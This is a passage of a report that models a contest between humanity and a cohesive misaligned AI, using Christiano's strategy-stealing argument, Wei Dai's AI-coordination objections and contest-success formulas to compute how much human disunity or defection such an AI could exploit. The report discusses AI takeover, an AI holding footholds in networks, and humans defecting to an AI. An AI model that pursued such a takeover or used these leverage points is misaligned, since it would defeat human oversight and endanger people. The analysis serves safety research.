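# How much coordination loss humanity could afford against a cohesive AI adversary

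## The question and where it comes from

Coordination loss is the strength a group loses because its members do not act together. In AI safety, the idea applies to a conflict in which a misaligned AI system, one whose goals differ from what people want, holds a small share of the world's resources and directs all of it to one purpose. Humanity holds nearly everything else but divides it among governments, firms and households that often work against one another. How much of its strength could humanity lose this way before the AI wins? The answer depends on the size of humanity's lead, how well the AI uses what it has and what counts as winning, none of which is settled.

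The question comes from a hypothetical case in Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), in which unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 percent. Christiano hoped that at least 99 percent of the universe's resources would then end up serving human purposes, in expectation. He based this hope on a symmetry argument from Jessica Taylor's work on coalitions in games with a fixed total prize. If humans form 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and every group gathers influence as effectively as the AI does, nothing distinguishes the hundred players. Each should therefore finish with about 1 percent of the influence, which gives humans about 99 percent in total.

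The premise, which Christiano named the strategy-stealing assumption, is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains it a similar amount. In game theory, a player "steals" a strategy by doing what the opponent could have done in the same position. The influence also has to be flexible, meaning that humans can decide later what to do with it, because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. Making money is easy to copy, since an aligned AI can follow the same business plan as an unaligned one and pay the proceeds into a different account. Favouring partners who share one's values is harder to copy. It works better for whoever has more such partners, so a majority can copy it from a minority but not the reverse.

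The symmetry argument does not require the 99 groups to cooperate with each other. It requires only that each group be as effective within its own hundredth as the AI is within its hundredth. Human division does its damage by making groups less effective within their own hundredths.

### Where the symmetry breaks

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. The first, which he thought the most important, is that people might be able to build smart AI but not align it, which would leave them without a comparable AI of their own to help them gain influence. Two later entries concern coordination.

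One of them, "short-term unity and coordination", is that AIs may have long-term values that are easier to state, formalize and reason about than human values are. Several such AIs could agree on an explicit compromise between their goals and pursue it jointly, whereas humans who pool resources must find a way to govern what the pool produces. So the unaligned AIs, with 1 percent of resources, might form a single very efficient coalition while humans fail to form 99 equally efficient ones.

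Christiano credited this failure mode to Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to the forum where the post appeared, who had described two routes to such a coalition. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Wei Dai suggested that AIs could merge into one agent by combining their utility functions, the formal statements of what each is trying to achieve. An AI that lets a human shut it down or alter it could probably not merge with an AI that does not, so the AIs on the human side might have to forgo this advantage. The second route, which needs no utility functions, is a company staffed by AGIs (artificial general intelligences), systems that could do the full range of human work. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019) argued that human companies stop growing at a certain size because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than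 their number. He argued that a company whose workers were all AGIs loyal to its chief executive would avoid almost all the costs that come from differing values, such as monitoring and auditing staff and losing trades to mistrust.

The idea of a cohesive adversary comes from these arguments. It means an AI system, or many copies of one, that acts as a single decision-maker with no internal free-riding, where free-riding is contributing less than one's share because the efforts of others bring the benefit anyway. Both posts are based on reasoning about how such systems might work, and neither includes a measurement. The second route is also open to humans. Wei Dai thought it plausible that some countries would place all their productive resources under one AGI, perhaps loyal to a supreme leader or a small group, which would make the humans involved more cohesive but have obvious political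 drawbacks. His November 2025 list, *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, still includes high coordination ability among AIs and the concentration of resources and power that could follow.

The other failure mode, "other preferences", is that people want things besides long-run influence. Christiano wrote that if the AI devotes all its resources to shaping the future and humans devote a tenth of theirs, the AI might well end up with 10 percent of the influence instead of 1 percent. He did not show the arithmetic, but if the AI starts with 1 unit of resources out of 100, humans commit 9.9 units against its 1, which gives the AI a little over 9 percent of the total committed. He regarded this as a one-time advantage that a majority might reverse, for instance by taxing savers. He was somewhat more worried about scruples, because an agent that does not care how it acquires resources can pull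 ahead of people who do, unless the majority agrees to crush anyone unscrupulous.

A humanity in perfect agreement might still choose to spend nine-tenths of its wealth on the present. That spending becomes a coordination loss when everyone would prefer a larger common effort but each person leaves it to others. Christiano's tenth could describe either situation, and we couldn't determine which from spending data alone.

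### Christiano's replies and Wei Dai's doubts

Christiano did not expect short-term unity to be a big problem. He saw two limits on how serious it could be: how much efficiency a large coalition really gains, and how good the governance mechanisms are that humans can use to form their own coalitions. He thought the existing mechanisms were adequate for people who want flexible influence. They can hold lotteries, in which many small holders pool their resources and one wins a block large enough to use efficiently. Someone who contributes a tenth of the pool has a one-in-ten chance of winning it, so nobody loses in expectation. They can divide a coalition's gains equitably and negotiate afterwards about their use. They can also let members vote to overrule certain uses, delegate different powers to different bodies or rely on trusted parties. He added that many of these mechanisms work much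 better among people who have similar preferences or trust each other to behave decently.

Much depends on that last condition, because a divided humanity is already short of trust. The lottery is also better suited to influence that only the winner enjoys than to defence against a common enemy, which protects even those who didn't buy a ticket.

His broadest reply is that a large human coalition does not need strategy-stealing, because a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad. If 99 percent of the world's resources are used against the other 1 percent, whether one side can copy the other's strategy hardly matters. But this reply assumes that the majority would act together for long enough to stop the minority, which is the point in dispute.

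In the comments under Christiano's post, Wei Dai questioned an earlier step in the argument. Christiano expected groups with diverse preferences to approach efficient outcomes eventually, since an inefficient outcome leaves some change that every member would prefer. Wei Dai replied that this amounts to saying coordination is easy, at least in the long run, when it could be hard. He cited the economist Robin Hanson's view that governance is hard as an objection to the governance mechanisms. He wrote that his own uncertainty probably covered both ends of the spectrum, from easy to hard.

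Wei Dai pressed a different objection, which would hold even if humans agreed on everything. An aligned AI respects its user's wishes, but users may not recognise which resources will matter later, while an unaligned AI plans for the long term with superhuman skill. Christiano replied that an aligned AI need not observe or copy the rival's plan. It would use whatever procedure the rival used to find the plan, and alignment research is meant to supply such a procedure. Wei Dai asked how an AI that follows its user's short-term wishes could do this. Near the end of a long exchange, Christiano argued that a user who expects the rivals' resources to prove more useful would want the AI to do as the rivals do, and added that he would probably have little time to continue. Wei Dai compared the user's situation to playing chess against a superhuman AI. The player can see that the opponent is taking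 up better positions but can do nothing about it, short of handing every move to another AI that plays directly to win. If Wei Dai is right, the AI side achieves more per unit of resources than humans do, and closer human cooperation would offset that advantage without removing it.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, accepted that humans who had solved alignment and held 99 percent of resources would probably keep at least that share, provided they were not fighting among themselves. Christiano concluded that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is close enough to the truth to act on. In an informal poll on the same page, 23 readers gave that conclusion probabilities ranging from 5 to 75 percent, with a median of 28 percent. The respondents were self-selected, so the poll is weak evidence about who was right.

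### The quantities involved

Turning the dispute into a calculation takes five quantities.

- The resource ratio, R, is human resources divided by the AI side's resources, with both in one stated unit such as dollars, computing power or working minds. Christiano's case has R = 99. The choice of unit matters, because a side with 1 percent of the world's wealth might hold a much larger share of its computing power.
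- The effectiveness multiplier, E, is how much more the AI side achieves per unit of resources than a united humanity would. If strategy-stealing holds for a united humanity, E is 1.
- Coordination efficiency, c, is the fraction of human resources that takes effect in the contest, compared with a fully united humanity. Coordination loss is 1 − c. At c = 0.1, nine-tenths of humanity's potential effort comes to nothing.
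- Decisiveness, m, is how strongly an advantage in effort raises the chance of winning.
- The target probability, p, is the chance of winning that humans want to keep.

Break-even cohesion, written c*, is the lowest coordination efficiency at which humans still reach the target probability.

Decisiveness is a parameter, m, in a contest success function, a formula that turns two sides' efforts into each side's chance of winning. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) describes combat with a version named after the economist Gordon Tullock. In this version, a side's chance of winning is its effort raised to the power m, divided by the sum of both sides' efforts each raised to the power m. Only the ratio of the efforts matters, so doubling both leaves the chances unchanged. A side with twice its opponent's effort wins 67 percent of the time when m is 1, 80 percent when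 m is 2 and 94 percent when m is 4. High decisiveness therefore favours whichever side is ahead after coordination losses, which may not be the side with more resources.

The value of c in turn depends on the aggregation rule, which is how members' efforts combine into the strength of the group. Efforts may simply add up, as money does in a common fund. The group may be only as strong as its weakest member, as when one lax country lets an infection through a quarantine. Or the best single effort may be enough for everyone, as when one laboratory finds a vaccine. The same quarrel can therefore greatly weaken a group under one rule but barely affect it under another.

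### A share, a survival or a bargain

Christiano's case concerns a share of the future. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a paper on contest models for engineers, defines a contest success function as the fraction of a prize that a player receives and treats winner-take-all as a special case. Under this fractional reading, division among humans reduces their share, but rarely to zero. With R = 99 and E = m = 1, for example, lowering c from 1 to 0.1 reduces the human share from 99 percent to about 91 percent. People who care only about the size of humanity's share could then tolerate a good deal of disunity.

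When the contest is over survival rather than shares, the same formula gives the chance of winning outright, and the loser keeps nothing. A 99 percent chance of surviving one fight becomes about 90 percent over ten independent fights, and a 91 percent chance becomes about 38 percent. (These figures, like those for shares, are illustrative and not taken from a source.) The target probability therefore matters in a way that it does not for shares, because a humanity facing repeated challenges would need a very high chance of surviving each one. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a confrontation of this kind. If the humans trust the AGI and it attacks, it takes over; if both sides move to fight, both suffer heavy losses. Whenever the AGI expects to do at least as well by confronting humans as by holding back, conflict is the only equilibrium,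 meaning the only pair of choices that neither side would change alone. But the model has just two players, the AGI and "the human authorities", and ranks their payoffs from high to very low without numbers. Because it assumes that humanity is united, it can't be used to estimate how much disunity would reduce humanity's chances.

The two sides may also settle without a fight, and then c affects the terms. Workers get more by bargaining together than singly, but only while the employer needs them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. In its model, the value of human cooperation falls to zero as AIs cease to depend on humans, however many AIs there are, because competition among AIs sets the price of what humans supply but doesn't create demand for it. Copies of one model may not compete at all and may instead bargain as a single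 party. Even a fully united humanity would gain nothing by withholding what the AIs no longer need. Division among AIs can also hurt humans, because if several AIs care somewhat about people, each prefers that another support them.

Threats can also distort a bargain. Christiano imagined a world where 99 percent of agents hold one set of values and 1 percent hold another, and the small group threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. The majority cannot copy that strategy, because it has far more to lose. He had no firm view of how serious the problem was, though he could imagine it being "a big deal". Unity might help the majority refuse, but the threat does not depend on having more resources than the majority, so a 99-to-1 resource advantage gives no assurance against it.

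Nobody appears to have published a calibrated estimate of break-even cohesion for any of these outcomes. Two searches of the preprint literature found none, but they did not cover blogs, policy papers or the press, where an informal figure may exist. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) contains the nearest model. The paper proves that a pro-human movement facing a strong enough opponent is most likely to win when completely united, and that its chance of winning falls towards zero as it splits into more and more parts. Its worked example varies the opponent's strength from 0.5 to 4 and divides the opponent into 10 parts. These values illustrate the theorem and were not measured from any real movement or AI system.

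## Theory: the break-even calculation

A contest success function and the five quantities above are enough to calculate break-even cohesion. Contest success functions come from the economics of conflict. The break-even calculation and its worked figures are original to this report.

### The ratio form

Economists call Tullock's version of the contest success function the ratio form. Jack Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) expresses it as odds. One side's chance of winning divided by the other's equals the ratio of their efforts, raised to the power m. A side that makes three times its opponent's effort therefore has odds of 3 to 1 when m is 1 and 9 to 1 when m is 2.

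The chances depend only on this ratio, a property economists call scale invariance. This simplifies the break-even calculation, because the AI side's resources can count as one unit whatever their actual size.

Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived the ratio form from a short list of conditions. The most important is that a contest between two parties should not depend on the efforts of anyone else. But Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, points out that such proofs need at least three contestants and that counterexamples exist for two. The conditions therefore do not imply the ratio form for a fight between humanity and one AI, and using it there is a convenient assumption.

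The ratio form can also be derived by assuming that each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor, and that the better performance wins. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, describe how one particular distribution of the random factor produces this form, where a higher m means luck matters less. The contest approaches a lottery that ignores effort as m approaches zero, and a certain win for the side with more effort as m grows without limit.

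The case m = 1 has a simpler interpretation. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, describes a tournament in which firms pay for independent research trials and the best single result wins the prize. If humans run 99 trials and the AI runs one, and every trial is equally likely to produce the best result, humans win 99 times in 100. A conflict that depended on finding one superior weapon design might work like this, though a long war might not. Many models restrict m to 1 or less, but *Contest Functions* explains that they do so for a technical reason, which is to help ensure that the model has an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. The restriction is therefore not evidence about how decisive real conflicts are.

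### Solving for break-even cohesion

Let the AI side have one unit of resources, so that humans have R units. Coordination losses reduce human effort to cR. The AI's single unit does as much as E units would do in the hands of a united humanity. The human chance of winning is then

(cR)^m / ((cR)^m + E^m)

The AI's chance has the same denominator, with E^m on top. Three steps lead to c*:

1. Set the human chance equal to the target p, and divide it by the AI's chance, 1 − p. The denominators cancel, leaving p/(1 − p) = (cR/E)^m.
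2. Take the m-th root of both sides, which gives cR/E = (p/(1 − p))^(1/m).
3. Multiply both sides by E/R, which leaves c alone on the left.

c* = (E/R) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/m)

The first factor, E/R, is the coordination efficiency at which the fight is even. The second is the ratio of human to AI effective effort needed to reach the target chance of winning. A 90 percent chance of winning means odds of 9 to 1, so humans need nine times the AI's effective effort if m is 1 but only three times if m is 2.

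In Christiano's 99-to-1 case with E = 1, c* for even odds is 1/99, or about 1 percent, so humans could waste about 99 percent of their strength. This holds for any value of m, because equal efforts give equal chances at any level of decisiveness. For a 90 percent chance, humans need 9.1 percent coordination if m is 1 and 3 percent if m is 2. For a 99 percent chance, they need 100 percent coordination if m is 1, so any loss puts the target out of reach. They need about 10 percent if m is 2 and about 3 percent if m is 4.

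A lead of 4 to 1 leaves much less room for coordination loss, since even odds require 25 percent coordination. A 90 percent chance requires 75 percent at m = 2 and is impossible at m = 1, where the formula gives 225 percent.

| Resource ratio | Target chance | c* if m = 1 | c* if m = 2 | c* if m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 99 | 50% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| R = 99 | 90% | 9.1% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
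| R = 99 | 99% | 100% | 10% | 3.2% |
| R = 4 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| R = 4 | 90% | 225% | 75% | 43% |
| R = 4 | 99% | 2,475% | 249% | 79% |

All figures in the table assume E = 1. A figure above 100 percent means that even a perfectly united humanity would miss the target. With a 4-to-1 lead and m at 1, it would have at most an 80 percent chance.

These targets apply to a single fight. To have a 90 percent chance of surviving ten independent fights, humanity needs a nearly 99 percent chance of surviving each one. In the 99-to-1 case, this raises c* from 9.1 percent to about 95 percent at m = 1, and from 3 percent to about 10 percent at m = 2.

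### What the effectiveness multiplier includes

Break-even cohesion rises in direct proportion to E, so humans need ten times as much coordination against an AI that is ten times as effective per unit. E could be high because the AI is more skilled or because it is more committed. In Christiano's example, people devote a tenth of their resources to long-run influence while the AI devotes everything. If even a united humanity would choose to commit only a tenth, the AI achieves ten times as much per unit of resources held, and E is 10. For a 90 percent chance at R = 99 and m = 1, humanity then needs 91 percent coordination.

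Such a difference in commitment may be normal between unequal sides. Hirshleifer (1991) argued in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contenders have good reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting, and that this often improves their position relative to richer ones. The richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough. So a resource ratio of 99 could easily overstate the ratio of efforts, even if humans did not quarrel among themselves.

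E can also be less than 1. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, give each side a weight in the formula because defenders usually, though not always, have an advantage over attackers with the same number of weapons. If humans are defending and would beat an equally large AI side two times out of three, E is 0.5 at m = 1, which halves every c* in that column of the table. At m = 2, the same win rate would mean an E of about 0.7. Inferring E from a record of wins and losses therefore requires knowing m.

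### What decisiveness does

When humans aim for better than even odds, a higher decisiveness m lowers c*, as the table shows. But a higher m raises the human chance only while human effort, cR, is greater than the AI's, E. With R = 99, E = 1 and coordination at 10 percent, human effort is 9.9 times the AI's, and raising m from 1 to 2 raises the human chance from 91 to 99 percent. If coordination falls to half of 1 percent, human effort is only about half the AI's, and the human chance drops from 33 percent at m = 1 to 20 percent at m = 2 and 6 percent at m = 4.

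The engineer Frederick Lanchester's combat equations are the extreme case, in which the larger force, adjusted for fighting effectiveness, is certain to win. Hirshleifer described them as the limit of the ratio form as m goes to infinity. In that limit, c* is E/R for every target, because even a slight advantage guarantees victory.

The high decisiveness that makes a divided humanity look safe on paper also makes underestimating E more dangerous. Suppose humans have R = 99 and 2 percent coordination, so their effective effort is about 2. They believe E is 1, but it is 3. At m = 1, their chance of winning is 40 percent, when they expected 66. At m = 4, it is 16 percent, when they expected 94. The value of m is itself uncertain, since Jia and Skaperdas found only a small body of work that estimates such functions from real conflicts.

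The benefit of better coordination also depends on m. In the ratio form, returns to effort diminish throughout if m is below 1. If m is above 1, each extra unit of effort brings a growing gain at first and a shrinking one later. The turning point, by Hirshleifer's formula, is at a winning chance of (m − 1)/2m. At m = 2 this is 25 percent, which humans reach when their effort is about 58 percent of the AI's. If humans are well ahead, more coordination adds little to their chance of winning but still cuts the remaining risk by a large fraction. When cR is much larger than E, doubling c roughly halves the AI's chance of winning at m = 1 and quarters it at m = 2.

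This calculation treats R as fixed, but in a long conflict the winner of one round may take resources from the loser and enter the next round stronger. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, concluded that one side is likely to end up dominant in the long run unless decisiveness is fairly low, because each success makes the next more likely. If humanity were slow to unite, its break-even point could rise in the meantime.

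### Shares and stalemates

*Rent seeking incentives in share contests* (Dickson et al., 2018) applies the formula to shares of a prize, such as the public funds for which lobbyists compete. This leaves the calculation of c* unchanged, with p as the target share, but the consequences of a shortfall differ. In Christiano's case with m = 1, humans get 98 percent with coordination of 50 percent and 99 percent with full unity. The difference is a hundredth of the future if these figures are shares, but a doubled risk of losing everything if they are chances of survival.

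In a contest for shares, groups that merely stay separate lose share only if m is above 1. In the version of the formula for many contestants, each one's share is its effort raised to the power m, divided by the sum of everyone's efforts raised to that power. Christiano's hundred equal players get 1 percent each at any m, so the 99 human groups get 99 percent between them. If they pooled their efforts and entered as a single contestant, they would still get 99 percent at m = 1, but they would get 99.99 percent at m = 2 and only 91 percent at m = 0.5. (In *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, exponents below 1 define the "poor-rewarding" regime.) Groups that also obstruct each other or leave the work to others lose some share at any m.

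People may also be content with much less than 99 percent. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* defines the share of resources that humans need to be as well off as they were before AI. Under the paper's formula for human welfare, this share is one divided by the factor by which AI has raised the productivity of the resources humans hold. If productivity rises tenfold, humans need a tenth of all resources. If they aim for that 10 percent share, the contest formula with R = 99 and E = m = 1 requires coordination of only about 0.1 percent. The paper's author, Aydin Mohseni, does not claim that the pre-AI baseline is the right standard, and his model is about bargaining. Even so, the example shows that a humanity seeking only a share of resources could tolerate far more division than one fighting for survival, provided that the AI side will leave it a share.

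Some contests have no winner. Economists allow for this by adding a constant to the denominator, which represents the weight of a draw. Suppose that this constant equals the AI's weight, with R = 99 and E = m = 1. If humans count a stalemate as survival, they need 8.1 percent coordination for a 90 percent chance of success, instead of the 9.1 percent they need when draws are impossible. If a stalemate leaves the AI entrenched and humans count it as failure, they need 18.2 percent, more than twice the 8.1 percent they need if they count it as survival.

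### Idle resources and resources that change sides

Coordination efficiency treats lost resources as idle. A government that stays neutral or a company that ignores the conflict reduces human effort without adding to the AI's. But some resources might work for the AI, such as hijacked data centres or a state that allies with it in the hope of beating rivals. Each unit that changes sides reduces human effort and also increases the AI's.

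Let d be the fraction of human resources that defects. Humans are left with (1 − d)R, and the AI now has 1 + dR units, which it uses with effectiveness E. Write S for the superiority in effort that the target demands, (p/(1 − p))^(1/m). Break-even then requires (1 − d)R = S × E × (1 + dR), and solving for d gives

d* = (1 − SE/R) / (1 + SE)

The numerator, 1 − c*, is the fraction that humans could leave idle. It is always 1 + SE times the fraction that could defect, so humans can tolerate less defection than idleness. This multiple rises with a more demanding target or a more effective AI.

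At even odds in the 99-to-1 case, with E = 1, humans can leave 99 percent of their resources idle but can let only 49.5 percent defect, at which point the AI holds half of all resources. At p = 0.9 and m = 1, they can leave 90.9 percent idle but can let only 9.1 percent defect.

| Resource ratio | Target chance | m | Could be idle | Could defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 99 | 50% | any | 99.0% | 49.5% |
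| R = 99 | 90% | 1 | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| R = 99 | 90% | 2 | 97.0% | 24.2% |
| R = 99 | 99% | 2 | 89.9% | 8.2% |
| R = 4 | 50% | any | 75.0% | 37.5% |
| R = 4 | 90% | 2 | 25.0% | 6.3% |

A little defection can do more harm than a lot of apathy. In the 99-to-1 case with m = 1, if a tenth of human resources is idle, the AI's chance of winning rises only from 1 percent to 1.1 percent. If that tenth defects to the AI instead, its chance rises to nearly 11 percent.

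The share of resources that humans could lose to defection depends on how well the AI uses what it gains. With E = 10, humans could leave 90 percent of their resources idle and still have even odds. They could let only 8.2 percent defect if the AI used the new resources ten times as well as humans do, which is plausible for computing power. If the defectors were people or factories that worked no better than before, humans could lose 45 percent. Neither defection figure includes the effects of secrets that defectors might bring or the distrust they would leave behind.

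### The difference form

The ratio form has a rival. Hirshleifer objected that under the ratio form a side that makes no effort loses everything as soon as its opponent makes any effort at all, however small. He also thought that the largest gain in battle should come when a force goes from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger, whereas the ratio form always puts the steepest gain at some point below equality. He proposed that the chance of winning should depend on the absolute gap between the two efforts:

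human chance = 1 / (1 + e^(k(E − cR)))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and k plays the part of m by saying how much each unit of the gap matters. Economists call this the difference form, or the logistic form after the S-shaped curve it produces. Solving for c as before gives

c* = (E + ln(p/(1 − p))/k) / R

where ln is the natural logarithm. At even odds the logarithm is zero and c* is E/R, the same as in the ratio form. For any other target the two forms generally disagree.

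With k = 0.04, one of the values in Hirshleifer's illustrations, and a target of 90 percent, humans need a lead of about 55 units of effort, however much the AI has. If the AI has 1 unit and humans have 99, with E = 1, humans need 56 effective units, so c* is 56 percent. If each side has a hundred times as much, so that the AI has 100 units and humans have 9,900, humans need 155 effective units and c* falls to 1.6 percent. The ratio form with m = 1 gives 9.1 percent in both cases.

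The difference form therefore gives no general answer for a 99-to-1 lead. Adding the same amount to both efforts leaves the chance of winning unchanged, so 1,099 units against 1,001 is as good as 99 against 1. We would also need to know the size of the conflict and a value of k in the same units, and Hirshleifer chose his values only to draw the curves.

Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit nearly ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He expected the difference form to apply where there are refuges, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. Humanity is spread over the planet and nobody would see the entire conflict clearly, which favours the difference form. But a refuge helps most against an enemy that eventually stops looking, and an AI with a single lasting goal might not stop.

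The two forms also differ in how they treat luck. *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* (Ewerhart and Sun) explains that the ratio form usually goes with noise that multiplies effort and the difference form with noise that is added to it, and considers additive noise equally plausible in some applications. If a lucky break makes a whole army twice as effective, the ratio form fits. If luck is worth about as much to a small force as to a large one, the difference form fits, so a small AI side could benefit enormously from luck and humans would need a lead of a fixed size to be safe.

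Recent work on AI does not always use the ratio form. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between two countries to build superintelligence with a logistic function of the leader's capability advantage. A parameter for technological uncertainty has the opposite effect to k, so as it approaches zero, even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Both contestants are human, so the paper provides no parameter value that would apply to a fight against an AI. *New contest success functions* (2014) offers a compromise between the ratio and difference forms, deriving a family of functions that mixes their invariance properties and includes both forms as special cases.

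Yu's headstarts also fall outside strict scale invariance, because they give a contestant some chance of winning before it makes any effort. Suppose an AI has the equivalent of 9 extra units because it is already inside important computer networks. With R = 99, E = m = 1 and even odds as the target, humans must match 10 units and need 10.1 percent coordination, compared with 1 percent without the headstart. If both sides then commit ten times as much effort while the headstart stays the same, the required coordination, c*, falls to 1.9 percent. A headstart of this kind matters most early in a conflict, before humans have mobilized.

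The choice of formula also affects whether the model predicts a fight. In the ratio form, two sides that want the same prize can never both stay unarmed, because the smallest effort by either would raise its chance of winning from a half to certainty. Nor can one side submit while the other arms. Hirshleifer showed that the difference form allows both outcomes. In one of his examples, the first player values the prize at 400 and the second at 100, with k = 0.04. The first puts in about 66 units of effort and the second puts in none, since any effort it made would exceed the expected gain. The second still keeps 6.7 percent. Submission may be a sensible choice if that is a share of the prize. But if it is the chance that humanity survives, people who each gave up because resisting took more effort than it was worth to them would together have accepted a 93 percent chance of losing everything.

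## Theory: how free-riding and aggregation produce the loss

The break-even formula gives the coordination efficiency that humans need, not what they would achieve. *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) traces the study of why groups underperform to Vilfredo Pareto, who imagined a measure that costs a thousand people one franc each and brings one person a thousand francs. Pareto expected the thousand to resist weakly and the one person to work hard and probably win. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that free-riding makes larger groups fall further short of the effort that would serve their members best. A cohesive adversary, like Pareto's one person, keeps the full benefit of whatever it does.

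### Equal actors who share the benefit

Suppose that n human actors, such as governments, face one AI. If the humans win, they all gain equally, regardless of who did the work, as they would if the prize were survival. Their total effort is the sum of their individual efforts. Each actor, including the AI, bears a cost of x^α/α for an effort of x, where the exponent α sets how quickly costs rise. When α is 1, cost is linear, so every unit of effort costs the same. When α is 2, cost is quadratic, so the marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) doubles when effort doubles.

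Esteban and Ray's model also has additive efforts and rising marginal costs. However, it can include many competing groups, and its α is one less than the α used here. The formula derived below does not appear in their paper, and the figures calculated from it are illustrative.

Let X be total human effort, y the AI's effort and q the human chance of winning. Each human actor values victory at V, and the AI values it at W. In the ratio form, one more unit of human effort raises q by mq(1 − q)/X, and one more unit of AI effort raises the AI's chance by mq(1 − q)/y.

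1. An actor deciding alone adds effort until its own gain from another unit equals the marginal cost, so Vmq(1 − q)/X = x^(α − 1).
2. Total effort X equals nx. Multiplying both sides by it gives Vmq(1 − q) = nx^α.
3. The AI follows the same rule but shares its gain with nobody, so Wmq(1 − q) = y^α.
4. Dividing the human equation by the AI's gives (x/y)^α = V/(nW), and therefore x/y = (V/W)^(1/α) × n^(−1/α).
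5. Actors who cooperate fully count the gain to all n of them, which replaces V with nV in step 1. The two n's then cancel, leaving x/y = (V/W)^(1/α).

Acting separately therefore multiplies the ratio of human to AI effort by n^(−1/α). Because chances in the ratio form depend only on that ratio, this factor can serve as the coordination efficiency:

c = n^(−1/α)

The result does not depend on the stakes or the decisiveness of the contest, though the derivation requires an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. Such an equilibrium always exists when m is 1 or less, but it may not exist when m is higher.

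| Human actors | c if α = 1 | c if α = 2 | c if α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 79% |
| 10 | 10% | 32% | 46% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 7% | 17% |

Suppose m = 1 and a fully united humanity would exert 99 times as much effort as the AI. With linear costs, humanity would have a 91 percent chance of winning if it were split into ten actors, but only 33 percent if it were split into two hundred. With quadratic costs, the chances would be 97 percent with ten actors and 88 percent with two hundred.

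Part of the damage comes from the AI's response. Take ten actors with linear costs, m = 1 and V equal to W. If they cooperate fully, they exert a total effort of 0.83V and the AI exerts only 0.08V, because it has little to gain by trying harder against a strong opponent. If they act separately, each side exerts 0.25V. Acting separately therefore cuts human effort to about 30 percent of its cooperative level and triples the AI's effort.

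An AI that commits everything from the start, as in Christiano's example, cannot respond in this way. In that case, if humans are well ahead and m is 1, c becomes roughly n^(−1/(α + 1)), which moves every figure in the table one column to the right. Ten actors with linear costs would keep about 32 percent of their strength instead of 10 percent.

### Why the cost curve matters so much

With linear costs, every unit of effort costs the same, so an actor supplies nothing if others already supply as much as it would want. Total human effort, relative to the AI's, is then no higher than if a single actor had faced the AI alone. With quadratic costs, the first units cost almost nothing, so every actor supplies some. An actor that receives a hundredth of the benefit of its effort cuts that effort, relative to the AI's, to a tenth, rather than to a hundredth as it would with linear costs.

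In Christiano's case, 99 human groups each match the AI in resources. Suppose each group also has the same stakes and costs as the AI. If costs are linear, the 99 groups together would make only as much effort as the AI, which gives them even odds. If costs are quadratic, they would make about ten times as much, which gives them a 91 percent chance of winning at m = 1. An AI with 1 percent of the world's resources could therefore be a serious or a minor opponent, depending on how costs rise with effort, which nobody has measured for such a conflict.

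Esteban and Ray give reasons to expect rising marginal costs. A day has only 24 hours, so people's remaining time becomes more valuable to them as they give more of it away. The same is true of money if people can't borrow freely, because each further contribution cuts into something they need more. For rich contributors who can borrow at a steady rate, the marginal cost is closer to constant. By this reasoning, free-riding would be worse if the defence against an AI depended mainly on money from wealthy states than if it depended on the working hours of scarce specialists.

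Esteban and Ray also found that larger groups win more often when costs are quadratic or steeper, even if members must divide the prize among themselves. When every member gets the full benefit of the prize, larger groups win more often as long as marginal cost rises at all. This is compatible with a formula in which more actors mean a lower c, because Esteban and Ray add members who bring their own time and money, whereas c measures the loss from splitting the same humanity into more actors. With quadratic costs, going from 10 to 200 actors who each match the AI raises the ratio of human to AI effort from 3.2 to 14, but splitting a humanity of fixed size into 200 actors instead of 10 lowers c from 32 to 7 percent.

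The advantage of larger groups can also disappear if taking part has a small fixed cost. *The Group Size Paradox Revisited* (Pecorino and Temimi, 2008) shows that, with such a cost, large groups fail to provide a benefit at all if one member's enjoyment of it sufficiently reduces what is left for others, as Olson had predicted. This applies to shares of the future's resources but not to survival, because one person's survival takes nothing from another's.

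The right value of n is unclear, but it makes more sense to count independent decision-makers than individual people, because governments overcome much of the free-riding inside their borders by taxing and conscripting. There might be two hundred decision-makers if every state acts alone, or two if the world divides into two well-organized blocs. If eight billion people acted separately instead, c would be about 0.001 percent, even with quadratic costs.

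The model also sets no limit on what anyone can spend, and it assumes the same α for the AI and the humans. An AI that can copy itself might have almost linear costs while its human opponents' costs rise steeply, in which case the simple formula for c no longer holds. People in experiments often contribute more than such models predict, so the table may be too pessimistic.

### Unequal stakes and sabotage

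Real actors don't all value victory equally. Kyung Hwan Baik showed in 1993 that when costs are linear and a group's effort is the sum of its members' efforts, only the member with the most to gain contributes. Baik and Lee (2025), in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, restate the result and prove it by contradiction. Suppose a member with a lower stake is contributing. It must have stopped at the point where the benefit of one more unit of effort equals its cost. The member with the highest stake would still gain from another unit at that point, so it would add more, and the first member would then do better to cut back.

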